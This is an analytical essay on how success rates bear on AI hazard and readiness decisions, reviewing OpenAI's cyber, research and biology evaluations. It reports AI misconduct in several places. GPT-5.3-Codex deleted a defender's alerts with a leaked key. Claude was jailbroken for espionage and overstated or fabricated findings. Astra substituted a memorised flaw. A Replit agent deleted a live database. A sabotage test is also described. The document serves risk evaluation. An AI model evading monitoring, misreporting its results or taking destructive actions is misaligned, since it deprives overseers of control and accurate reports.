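Both standards use the same formula. The threshold for taking an action is the harm from taking it wrongly, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from wrongly holding back. Wrongly adding safeguards usually does little harm, while wrongly trusting an agent usually does a lot.

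If the relative sizes of the losses reverse, the risk claim needs the high threshold and the readiness claim needs the low one. Suppose a model helps doctors but might also help people write slightly better spam. If withholding it would do nine times as much harm as the spam, the developer should withhold it only if the chance of the spam problem is above 90%. Similarly, if a failed chore does a ninth as much harm as a successful one does good, an agent that succeeds more than 10% of the time is worth using.

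The employer's formula compares the agent with leaving the job undone. If a person already does the job with success rate h, and the agent would save s on each job, the agent is the better choice when:

p > h − s / (B + L)

Suppose a success earns $10, a failure costs $190, a clerk gets 99% of cases right, and an agent would save $6 per case. To be worth replacing the clerk, the agent needs a success rate above 96%, although 95% would be enough for work that nobody does now. This comparison partly answers the objection that people make mistakes too. An employer can accept an agent that makes more mistakes than the clerk, but only as many more as the savings justify.

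Both formulas depend on whose losses are counted. An employer who ignores harm to customers will set the success threshold for autonomy too low. A developer that withholds a model bears all of its own lost revenue, but the public would bear most of the harm from a missed danger. Legal liability, as in the ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot, makes the company bear some of the harm to others. Nobody can estimate the harm from a catastrophe precisely, and raising the ratio from 99 to 999 cuts the threshold for a hazard from 1% to 0.1%. The formulas are therefore most useful for making people state their assumptions, preferably before they see the test results.

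### A chance that the danger exists is not a success rate

The first threshold applies to q, how likely someone thinks it is that the hazard is present. The second applies to p, how often the model succeeds. Both are percentages, so people easily confuse them.

One genuine success in a hundred attempts gives an estimated p of 1%, but the tester can be practically certain that the model can do the task. A tester who has seen only failures has to estimate q. Suppose she initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model would succeed on one attempt in ten, and an 80% chance that it couldn't do the task at all. Ten failures in a row lower the 20% to 8%, still well above a threshold of 1%. She would need 31 failures in a row to get below 1%, or 320 if the success rate she suspected were one in a hundred.

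The common defence of the low standard for hazards, that it is better to be safe than sorry, is a good reason to act on a 1% chance that a danger exists. A model that certainly has a skill but succeeds on only 1% of attempts is worrying for different reasons: an attacker can retry, or someone may improve the model. The argument that a few failures don't prove inability, by contrast, is about q. People who treat all of these as one argument for caution can end up applying a threshold for q to a measured success rate.

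Google DeepMind made the opposite mistake when it cited a lack of consistent help as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no dangerous capabilities in biology. A model can have a dangerous capability and still help only some of the time, so a low p doesn't show that the capability is absent. A low p could show that harm is unlikely, but only if users get few tries or can't tell good answers from bad ones.

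Employers can confuse the two as well. Suppose a manager is 95% sure that an agent will always do a job correctly, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will always get it wrong. A second agent is known to fail at random on one job in twenty. Each agent has a 95% chance of getting its first job right. If the manager can see failures, she can stop using the first agent after one mistake, whereas the second will make about five mistakes in every hundred jobs for as long as she uses it. If she can't see failures, the first agent might get all hundred jobs wrong.

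To estimate the chance of harm, a tester needs both quantities. If an attacker can make k independent attempts, then:

chance of harm = q × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

Suppose testers think it is 50% likely that a model has acquired a skill and that, if it has, it succeeds on 1% of attempts. An attacker with one attempt has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, while an attacker with a hundred attempts has a 32% chance. A developer that tolerates at most a 1% chance of harm could accept the risk from the first attacker but not the second, although the testers' estimates are the same in both cases.

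### Three features that decide how often a system must succeed

The success rate that makes a system worth using for a task depends on whether attempts are easy to repeat, whether someone can recognise a success, and what loss a failure causes or what it reveals. The arithmetic is the same whether the user is an employer or a criminal.

Let a be the cost of making and checking one attempt, f the further loss if it fails, and B the gain if it succeeds. An attempt is worth making when p × B is greater than a + (1 − p) × f, which means:

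p > (a + f) / (B + f)

If failures cost nothing beyond the attempt, the threshold falls to a/B, so the expected cost per success must be lower than what the success is worth. If attempts are almost free but failures are expensive, the threshold becomes the employer's L/(B + L).

The ability to recognise success changes f. Someone who can spot a failed attempt discards it and loses only the resources spent making and checking it. If nobody can spot the failure, the attempt causes damage.

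The threshold can change greatly with the consequences of failure. In Irregular's encryption challenge, the model succeeded on 1.7% of attempts, and each attempt cost $3.81. Suppose a success would let a thief steal $5,000. If failures have no consequences, any success rate above about 0.08% makes an attempt worthwhile, and the model's rate is about twenty times that. If each failure costs the thief $20,000 on average, because it might lead the police to him, he needs a success rate of about 80%.

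The formula treats each attempt separately, so f has to include the value of any later opportunities that a failure destroys. For a spy who loses access to a valuable target, those opportunities may be worth more than anything else.

### Crimes that need dependable success

Suppose an attacker keeps trying to enter one particular network until he either gets in or alerts the defenders, which ends the operation. If each failed attempt alerts them with probability d, his overall chance of getting in is:

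p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Success rate per attempt | No failure alerts defenders | 1% of failures do | 10% do | 50% do | Every failure does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of getting in, the attacker needs a success rate of only 8% when one failure in a hundred alerts the defenders, but 47% when one in ten does and 90% when every failure does. The success rate a model needs to threaten a network therefore depends heavily on how often that network detects failed attempts. A cyber range without defenders, such as "The Last Ones", can measure the model's success rate (p) but not the chance that a failure alerts the defenders (d).

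Laboratory work can require reliable success even if nobody is watching, because each attempt is slow and uses up materials. Suppose a group has the time and money for eight attempts at making something dangerous. If a model's instructions work 5% of the time, the group has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. For a 90% chance, the instructions would have to work 25% of the time, or 68% if the group could afford only two attempts. By contrast, a hacker's program that restarts once an hour could make eight attempts in a working day and continue overnight. A novice who can't tell which step went wrong may also learn little from a failed experiment.

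The same holds for any harmful act that a single failure would expose, because whoever tries it has to succeed on the first attempt.

A developer should be careful about taking comfort from this, because the formulas only show which attackers have good reason to try, and others may try anyway. A careful spy might wait for a dependable model, but a reckless attacker, or one who overestimates the model, might go ahead at a success rate of 10%, and that single attempt would have a 10% chance of doing harm. In the laboratory example, a 34% chance of success is far above a threshold of 1%. Low reliability therefore reduces the danger most when the harm is moderate and the attackers have a lot to lose. When the harm would be catastrophic, even one attempt at a low success rate may be too great a risk.

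### An espionage campaign that succeeded occasionally

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that does not fit neatly into either category. In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it calls a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group got into about 10% to 17% of its targets.

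This state group proceeded even though it apparently failed to breach most of its targets. The three features help explain why it tolerated those failures, which seems surprising for a state group spying on governments.

The operators persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Repeating an attempt took them little effort because Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations per second. They could also attack several targets at once, so a failure against one did not delay the others.

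Recognising success was harder. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, but this took little time. In Anthropic's example of an attack on one target, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the next stage. Even at ten minutes for each of the 30 targets, that review would have taken five hours.

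The operators also kept control of the steps where a mistake could have serious consequences. They approved the move from looking around a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to reach other systems, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic does not explain why the operators chose those steps, but companies that deploy agents similarly have people approve actions that would be hard to undo.

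According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. A lower success rate means more activity for each intrusion, so it can expose an attacker even if no single failure does. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified the organisations affected. By then the group had stolen data, and it seems to have passed its continuing access to other teams. The group lost its accounts but kept some of what it had gained, so f in the formula is smaller than one might expect for a spy.

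The success rate is only a rough guide, because Anthropic can see only how people use its own models and counts only the intrusions it could confirm. The report also gives the number of targets rather than attempts, so readers can't calculate a rate per attempt. Still, occasional success was enough across the list of targets, as long as people caught the model's errors along the way. Anthropic considered those errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An attacker who wanted to do without human operators would have the same problem as an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. That obstacle may be smaller now, since the best models of late 2026 are far more dependable on cyber ranges than those of 2025.

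### Four thousand mathematics problems

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 is the clearest example of useful work that tolerates failure. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, so it produced something worth publishing on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 sets as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Full solutions make up about 6% of the problems attempted.

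No bank would let an agent with that success rate make payments. Yet Leech and colleagues suggest that the day of the release may have been the biggest in the history of mathematics. A solved problem is just as valuable even if the model failed on ten others.

The attempts were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including the failures. Failures may have cost more, as they did in Irregular's hacking tests, but even several times that amount would be a modest price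 for solving a problem that had been open for decades.

Someone still has to tell the good proofs from the bad ones. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, explains that Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem written in the code, but a person has to confirm that this is the theorem in the paper.

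A formal statement can differ in small ways from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. A careless version in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false, since 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean would accept this statement as well-formed code but reject any attempted proof of it.

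They can also differ greatly. Of the 290 theorems in the release that had Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Anyone who counted every paper with Lean code as a machine-checked solution would have been wrong about roughly one in eight.

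Checking a statement usually takes much less work than checking a whole proof. However, Xena describes another company's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the blog's author could not check it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. These costs belong in a, the cost of making and checking an attempt, and for very large proofs they could exceed the cost of running the model.

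The failures that went undetected before release did little damage. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers because of one sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, and they call this normal for research at this level.

The sign error was in one paper, but the other two depended on it. Failures in mathematics do little harm only while nobody builds on them. One paper in the release studies which equations have solutions in fractions, and it relies on two other new results from that release. A model that kept building on its own unchecked results would soon have the same problem as an agent with a hundred-step job, where one early mistake can spoil the rest.

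This does not count as readiness for the papers without Lean code, because mathematicians have to read them and OpenAI warned that some might contain errors. For the papers with Lean code, the computer checks every step and a person mainly has to read the statement, so the readiness claim holds for the model and the checker together.

### Code that someone checks

Software has some of the same advantages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call software "somewhat the exception rather than the rule" among uses for agents, because programs can check the output and errors appear quickly. They contrast it with law, where a qualified lawyer has to judge the work, and with long-term planning, where there is no correct answer to check a plan against and early errors compound.

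Those checks can make a mediocre agent worth using. Suppose a correct change to a program is worth $200, and each attempt costs $50 for an agent to write and a person to review. If the tests and the reviewer catch every bad change, the agent is worth using at a success rate above 25%.

But the tests and the reviewer miss some failed changes. Let m be the share they miss, and suppose each missed change costs $10,000 to fix. Then the average further loss from a failure, f, is m × $10,000.

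| Share of failed changes that the checks miss | Average further loss per failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 25% |
| 2% | $200 | 62.5% |
| 10% | $1,000 | 87.5% |

A team with careful reviewers can therefore use a much weaker agent than a team whose reviewers approve any change that passes the tests. The figures are invented, but the required success rate will rise steeply with m whenever the harm from a missed failure far exceeds the benefit of a good change.

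Checks also have to happen before an error does damage. When Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, reviewing its code afterward could not have prevented the loss. Occasional success is enough in coding when the agent proposes changes and someone else decides whether to use them. An agent with direct access to live systems needs to be dependable, even if it is the same model doing the same kind of work.

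The table places the examples by the three features, with the airline's refund agent for comparison.

| Example | Cheap to repeat? | Can someone recognise success? | What a failure costs or reveals | Success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking any vulnerable target | Yes | Yes | Very little | Occasional |
| Breaking into one guarded network | Only until an alarm | Yes | May end the operation | Dependable |
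| Harmful laboratory work | No | Often only after a long trial | Time and materials | Dependable |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Yes, across about 30 targets | Yes, after a short human review | More activity, and eventually the accounts | Occasional for each target |
| OpenAI's mathematics release | Yes | Yes, if the Lean code states the main theorem | Computing time, or a withdrawn paper | Occasional |
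| Code proposed for review | Yes | Mostly | A rejected change, or sometimes a costly fault | Occasional if the checks are good |
| Airline refunds without supervision | No | Often not | Money, reputation and legal liability | Dependable |

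## What standards have developers applied in their published risk decisions?

OpenAI has applied both standards to hacking within a year. In December 2025 it decided that GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, fell short of its High danger level because it was too inconsistent. In September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at the next level up, Critical, on evidence that included one working attack on a browser and one on an operating system. For AI research, OpenAI has relied largely on single attempts, and for biology it compares a model's average score with experts' scores.

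### GPT-5.2-Codex falls short on consistency

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level for hacking if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

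OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains how the company applied this definition to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each attack required three skills. It used one test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | How OpenAI counted success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced vulnerabilities | Professional-level hacking puzzles, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string | Pass@12, from 16 attempts at each |
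| Automating a whole attack | 11 cyber ranges | A pass for at least one success in 16 attempts |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with real vulnerabilities | Average success rate on single attempts, with three attempts at each of 34 challenges |

A model can do well on the first two tests while failing most of the time. The standard estimate gives a pass@12 of 75% for a puzzle solved once in 16 attempts, and 95% for one solved twice. OpenAI says it took pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the best 12 attempts, a single success would be enough for full credit. A model with a 5% success rate on a cyber range has a 56% chance of passing it.

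CVE-Bench is stricter, and the model has to probe each application remotely, without its source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's security experts consider these vulnerabilities relatively straightforward, so a competent attacker should rarely miss one.

GPT-5.2-Codex did better on the puzzles than any earlier OpenAI model. It passed eight of the 11 ranges, one fewer than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI later reported its CVE-Bench score as 87%. The company called the model's performance strong but said it fell short of the sustained consistency that High requires. It explained that a "consistent pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones," is incompatible with large-scale attacks. OpenAI does not say what score would have been consistent enough.

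Irregular also tested the model for OpenAI, using only its medium and hard challenges.

| Irregular's challenges | Average success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | $5.90 |
| Attacking simulated networks | 79% | $32.80 |
| Evading detection | 49% | $17.90 |

At these prices, failed attempts would matter little to an attacker who could retry freely. But GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer operations that require the model to plan, choose between routes and recover from setbacks. That result supports OpenAI's decision better than the CVE-Bench score does, because it suggests the model could not carry out a long operation even occasionally. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published the number of attempts.

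### Does large-scale hacking require consistency?

OpenAI says it measures consistency because a consistent attacker can do more damage for the same money and is more likely to avoid defences that detect large numbers of attempted break-ins.

Perfect consistency would save an attacker little money at these success rates. An attacker who succeeds 87% of the time needs 1.15 attempts per success on average, instead of one.

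Detection is the better reason, but how much it matters depends on the length of the attack and the quality of the defence. Suppose an attack has ten stages, each about as hard as a typical CVE-Bench challenge, and the attacker retries each stage until it works or a defender notices a failure and ends the attack. If defenders notice every failure, a model with an 87% success rate completes the attack 25% of the time. If they notice one failure in ten, the same model completes it 86% of the time. This much inconsistency would therefore protect a closely watched network fairly well, but it would do very little to protect an ordinary one.

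Neither reason applies well to the second way a model can qualify as High. Someone looking for a flaw in a widely used program can usually install a copy and attack it on their own computer, where failures alert nobody. OpenAI would presumably reply that past attackers who used such flaws still needed consistency for the rest of the operation. But those attackers were people, and a person who spends months on a failed attempt can't restart as easily as a program can. Human operators can also make up for a model's inconsistency, as in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, where they checked the model's work and made the riskiest decisions themselves.

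OpenAI's stronger argument concerned the limits of its tests. The cyber ranges had no defenders and fewer distractions than a real network, and the hacking puzzles followed prepared routes. High scores could therefore overstate how well the model would do against a well-defended company. OpenAI also said it expected its models to reach High soon and was already expanding the monitoring it would need.

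### GPT-5.3-Codex gets the benefit of no doubt

Seven weeks later, in February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out. The model had passed all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", the scores on three tests that serve as early warnings.

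| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles, pass@12 | Same score | Same score |
| CVE-Bench, single attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber ranges, at least one success in 16 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: attacking simulated networks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: CyScenarioBench | None solved | None solved |

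(Irregular retested GPT-5.2-Codex for this comparison, which is why its figures differ from December's. The two models also ran in different software, so small differences mean little.)

OpenAI had ruled out the earlier model for inconsistency, yet the later model scored only three percentage points higher on OpenAI's consistency test. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that is about three more successes in 102 attempts. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, unless nearly all the failures came from a few challenges that the models always fail. If OpenAI's threshold is a single score, it must lie between 87% and 90%. If defenders notice every failure, the improvement would raise the chance of completing the ten-stage attack above from 25% to 35%.

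Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average over single attempts is also a poor measure of consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 87%, but it could have broken into anywhere from 62% to 85% of the applications on all three attempts. The range for GPT-5.3-Codex is 71% to 88%, so the newer model could have been less consistent.

The main change was on the cyber ranges, where OpenAI counted a single success as a pass. Between the two releases, OpenAI had added four ranges and closed an unintended route that GPT-5.2-Codex had used to pass an older one. GPT-5.3-Codex failed that older range but passed five that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. On one of the five, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how the program functioned and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when testers told them which memory addresses to use. These results are convincing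 evidence of greater ability, but because one success was enough to pass, they provide little evidence of how dependable the model is.

On another range, the model had to control a machine through connections that kept failing. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that could "reliably" do so. But OpenAI made 16 attempts at every range and reports only a pass here, which could mean anywhere from one to 16 successes. It could have published 15 success rates for whole attacks, which would have been much better evidence of consistency than a test of isolated web applications.

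The test most relevant to detection was a range with working defences, which would lock the model out temporarily if it triggered too many alarms at once. At first GPT-5.3-Codex triggered the alarms. It then found a key that the testers had left in a log by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the attack. The model failed after OpenAI removed the key, and GPT-5.2-Codex also failed the test. OpenAI therefore had little evidence that the newer model was better at avoiding detection, one of its two reasons for requiring consistency.

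The December and February decisions follow the same rule. OpenAI treats a model as High if it reaches the threshold on all three tests, and concludes that it is not High if it misses any of them. OpenAI says that even excellent scores on all three would not prove that a model is High. Until a model passes all three, therefore, the evidence has to suggest that it is dangerous, and afterwards OpenAI has to show that it isn't. A model that misses only the hardest threshold is still judged not High, so the hardest test limits how cautious the rule can be. Here, that was the test on which the two models differed by about three attempts.

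The precautions were fairly light. Anyone logged in could still use the model's hacking skills by default. OpenAI monitored conversations, sent some risky requests to a weaker model, and required people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. With precautions this light, even a small probability of danger would have justified applying them to GPT-5.2-Codex.

### Astra is rated Critical

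On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early tests of Astra, a model still in development, meant it could not rule out the Critical level. The company paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later but limited who could use the model's most advanced hacking skills.

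A model is Critical for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition mentions consistency, though "many" requires breadth.

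OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes different rules for counting successes. On ExploitBench, the model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. It gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full credit if any attempt lets it run code of its choice. A model with a 20% success rate on a flaw would have a 67% chance of full credit.

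Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, it could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. Neither score is a whole number of flaws out of 20, so both are presumably averages over repeated attempts. OpenAI had ruled out GPT-5.2-Codex at 87%, but on much easier tasks, so that score is not directly comparable with Astra's 39.0%. The scores do show that OpenAI no longer regarded frequent failure as reassuring.

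OpenAI published both single-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges on a single attempt and 99.2% within four, according to noze. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If all the challenges had been equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so most of its failures were on challenges it could seldom or never solve.

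The scoring on ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges, is strict. The model gets no credit for partial progress or for breaking in through a flaw other than the intended one. That makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but a criminal would not care which flaw worked, so the score is a low estimate of the danger.

The most direct evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Experts watched for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. When asked, Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system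 within 12 hours.

OpenAI doesn't disclose how many such tests it ran or how many failed. One genuine success is enough to show that Astra can do this at all, but anyone estimating how many such attacks a criminal could produce in a month would need those numbers. It is also unclear what counts as one attempt, because Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself at once. A single attempt could therefore contain dozens of smaller ones, with the model choosing among the results.

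Occasional success is a sensible standard for this hazard because attackers can retry on their own computers and test each attack by running it. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, they can reuse that attack against everyone who has that version of the software until its maker fixes the flaw.

The claim that Astra could do this to "many" well-defended systems is harder to support, because two successes do not establish it. OpenAI reports that Irregular's tests on real software and hardware broadened the evidence, with Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges, including attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may have defined "hardened" differently. The evidence would easily justify saying that OpenAI could not rule out the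 Critical level, but the stronger conclusion depends on how one reads "many".

Astra's average success rate on Irregular's evasion challenges was 52%, barely above GPT-5.2-Codex's 49% in December, although the exact challenges may have differed. Over the same period, the success rates for exploiting vulnerabilities and attacking simulated networks rose from about 80% to 100%. If avoiding detection had been essential for the Critical level, as OpenAI had said it was for High, the evasion result would have counted against the rating.

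### Safeguards that have to work every time

OpenAI released Astra despite the Critical rating because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. That judgement is a kind of readiness claim, and OpenAI used the strict standard, pass^k, for part of it. In one test, an automated attacker repeatedly tries to talk the model into giving harmful help, and OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if the model resists every attempt. Here, k is the number of attempts the attacker gets.

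OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help on a set of prompts designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate is an average, and a user can try more than once. If attempts were independent, someone with ten such prompts would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses separate systems to monitor conversations and block harmful answers.

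For biology, OpenAI argues that a single safeguard failure matters less because someone trying to make a weapon would probably need tailored help with many successive problems. Safeguards that usually work could therefore still stop the project. This argument is plausible for a novice who needs guidance throughout, but weaker for someone who lacks one crucial piece of information.

### AI research: ruling out a danger on single attempts

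OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. In December, the company ruled this out for GPT-5.2-Codex on the basis of four tests.

| Test | Task | How OpenAI counted success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce code changes that OpenAI's staff had made | Each run passes or fails hidden tests; number of runs not stated |
| MLE-bench | Reach bronze-medal standard in 30 machine-learning competitions | "pass@1 or pass@n" |
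| PaperBench | Reproduce the results of 10 research papers | Pass@1 |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Explain 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day | Pass@1 |

In the same document, the model could pass a hacking range by succeeding once in 16 attempts, but it had only one attempt at each task in a research test. Allowing a single attempt makes it easier to rule out a capability, because a model that sometimes succeeds at a task will often score zero on it.

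OpenAI's definition gives it a good reason to measure single attempts rather than the best of many. If the hazard is that a model could replace an engineer, then dependable success is part of the hazard, because an engineer who diagnosed one fault in ten and was wrong about the others would not keep the job for long. Reliability also matters because a wrong diagnosis may misdirect a research team for days, and a faulty change can waste a large training run.

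But a company could speed up its research without replacing anyone. Much of the work is easy to check, such as whether new low-level code runs faster and gives correct results, or whether a change to a training method reaches the target sooner. A developer with plenty of computing power could start a hundred attempts, let software discard the failures and give the best result to an engineer. With invented figures, if a model finds the cause of a fault on 10% of attempts, and each attempt costs $50 to make and check, the average cost per success is $500, which would be a bargain if the fault was holding up a whole team.

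How reliably a model must succeed depends on the task. It needs to be reliable when choosing which experiments to run or explaining a strange result that nobody can quickly verify, but not when making code faster. OpenAI's single-attempt scores support the narrow claim that GPT-5.2-Codex could not do an engineer's job. They are much weaker evidence that the model could not accelerate research, and the possibility of such acceleration is what makes self-improvement dangerous.

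OpenAI ruled out High for GPT-5.3-Codex using only OpenAI-Proof Q&A, again on single attempts, and Monorepo-Bench, a new version of the code-change test. By September it had dropped both tests. It said that scores on Monorepo-Bench were nearing the maximum and that some problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A had turned out to be unsolvable under the test's conditions. Some of the failures behind the earlier decisions may therefore have been due to faults in that test. This weakens the evidence for those decisions but doesn't show that they were wrong.

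In one of a new set of tests, Astra had to diagnose 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It succeeded on 32 (78.05%), which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. OpenAI does not state how many attempts Astra had at each fault. That number would help readers judge the nine failures, because a model that finds the right cause on its third attempt could still save researchers a great deal of time.

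In OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra became the company's first publicly released model to be rated High for self-improvement, according to the company's finding quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, about eleven weeks after Astra's release.

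OpenAI has also published a result for a neighbouring hazard, sabotage of AI research, using the opposite counting rule. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured whether GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage such research when told to, for instance by secretly planting a weakness in another model. OpenAI reports an average "best-of-10" score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Taking the best of ten attempts is cautious because it makes the model look as capable as it can be. But a real saboteur inside a laboratory might get only one chance before someone noticed, so sabotage depends on consistency more than many research tasks do, even though OpenAI reported it under the more lenient rule. As OpenAI acknowledges, Apollo's test did not measure whether the model could conceal what it had done.

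### Biology: average scores against experts

For biology, the tests mostly consist of questions with one answer each. OpenAI compares the model's average score with that of human experts, and has chosen roughly the level that an expert at the 80th percentile reaches as its usual threshold for High. OpenAI gives these results for Astra:

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
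|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as successes reverses the result of the third test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16, which gives an adjusted score of 54. Someone who got around the model's training might be able to extract correct answers to the refused questions, so the adjusted score is a sensible upper limit when the aim is to rule out a danger. It would be unsuitable as a measure of readiness, because an employer gains nothing from a refusal.

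Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company was less cautious about hacking in December 2025, when falling short on one of three tests was enough to rule out High. In the same assessment, OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High for biology even though it scored below both expert benchmarks on the published protocols. The difference between the two fields may be justified, because OpenAI believed severe cyberattacks required all three of the skills it tested, so lacking one would be a real barrier. The four biology tests are overlapping measures of practical laboratory knowledge, and a low score on one doesn't cancel a high score on another.

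OpenAI used four tests to assess whether the model Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, which includes helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. Each test measured how well the model could predict laboratory results. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse, so refusals are unlikely to explain the low scores. The company found the thresholds hard to set and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

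These scores are averages over many predictions, and an average can hide a rare success. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra on evading biosecurity screening. The version without refusals scored 0.728 on average, almost the same as its predecessor's 0.726, but one of its answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's reviewers doubted whether that answer would work in practice, so it is weak evidence of danger, but it shows that a model's best answer can improve while its average barely changes.

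### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

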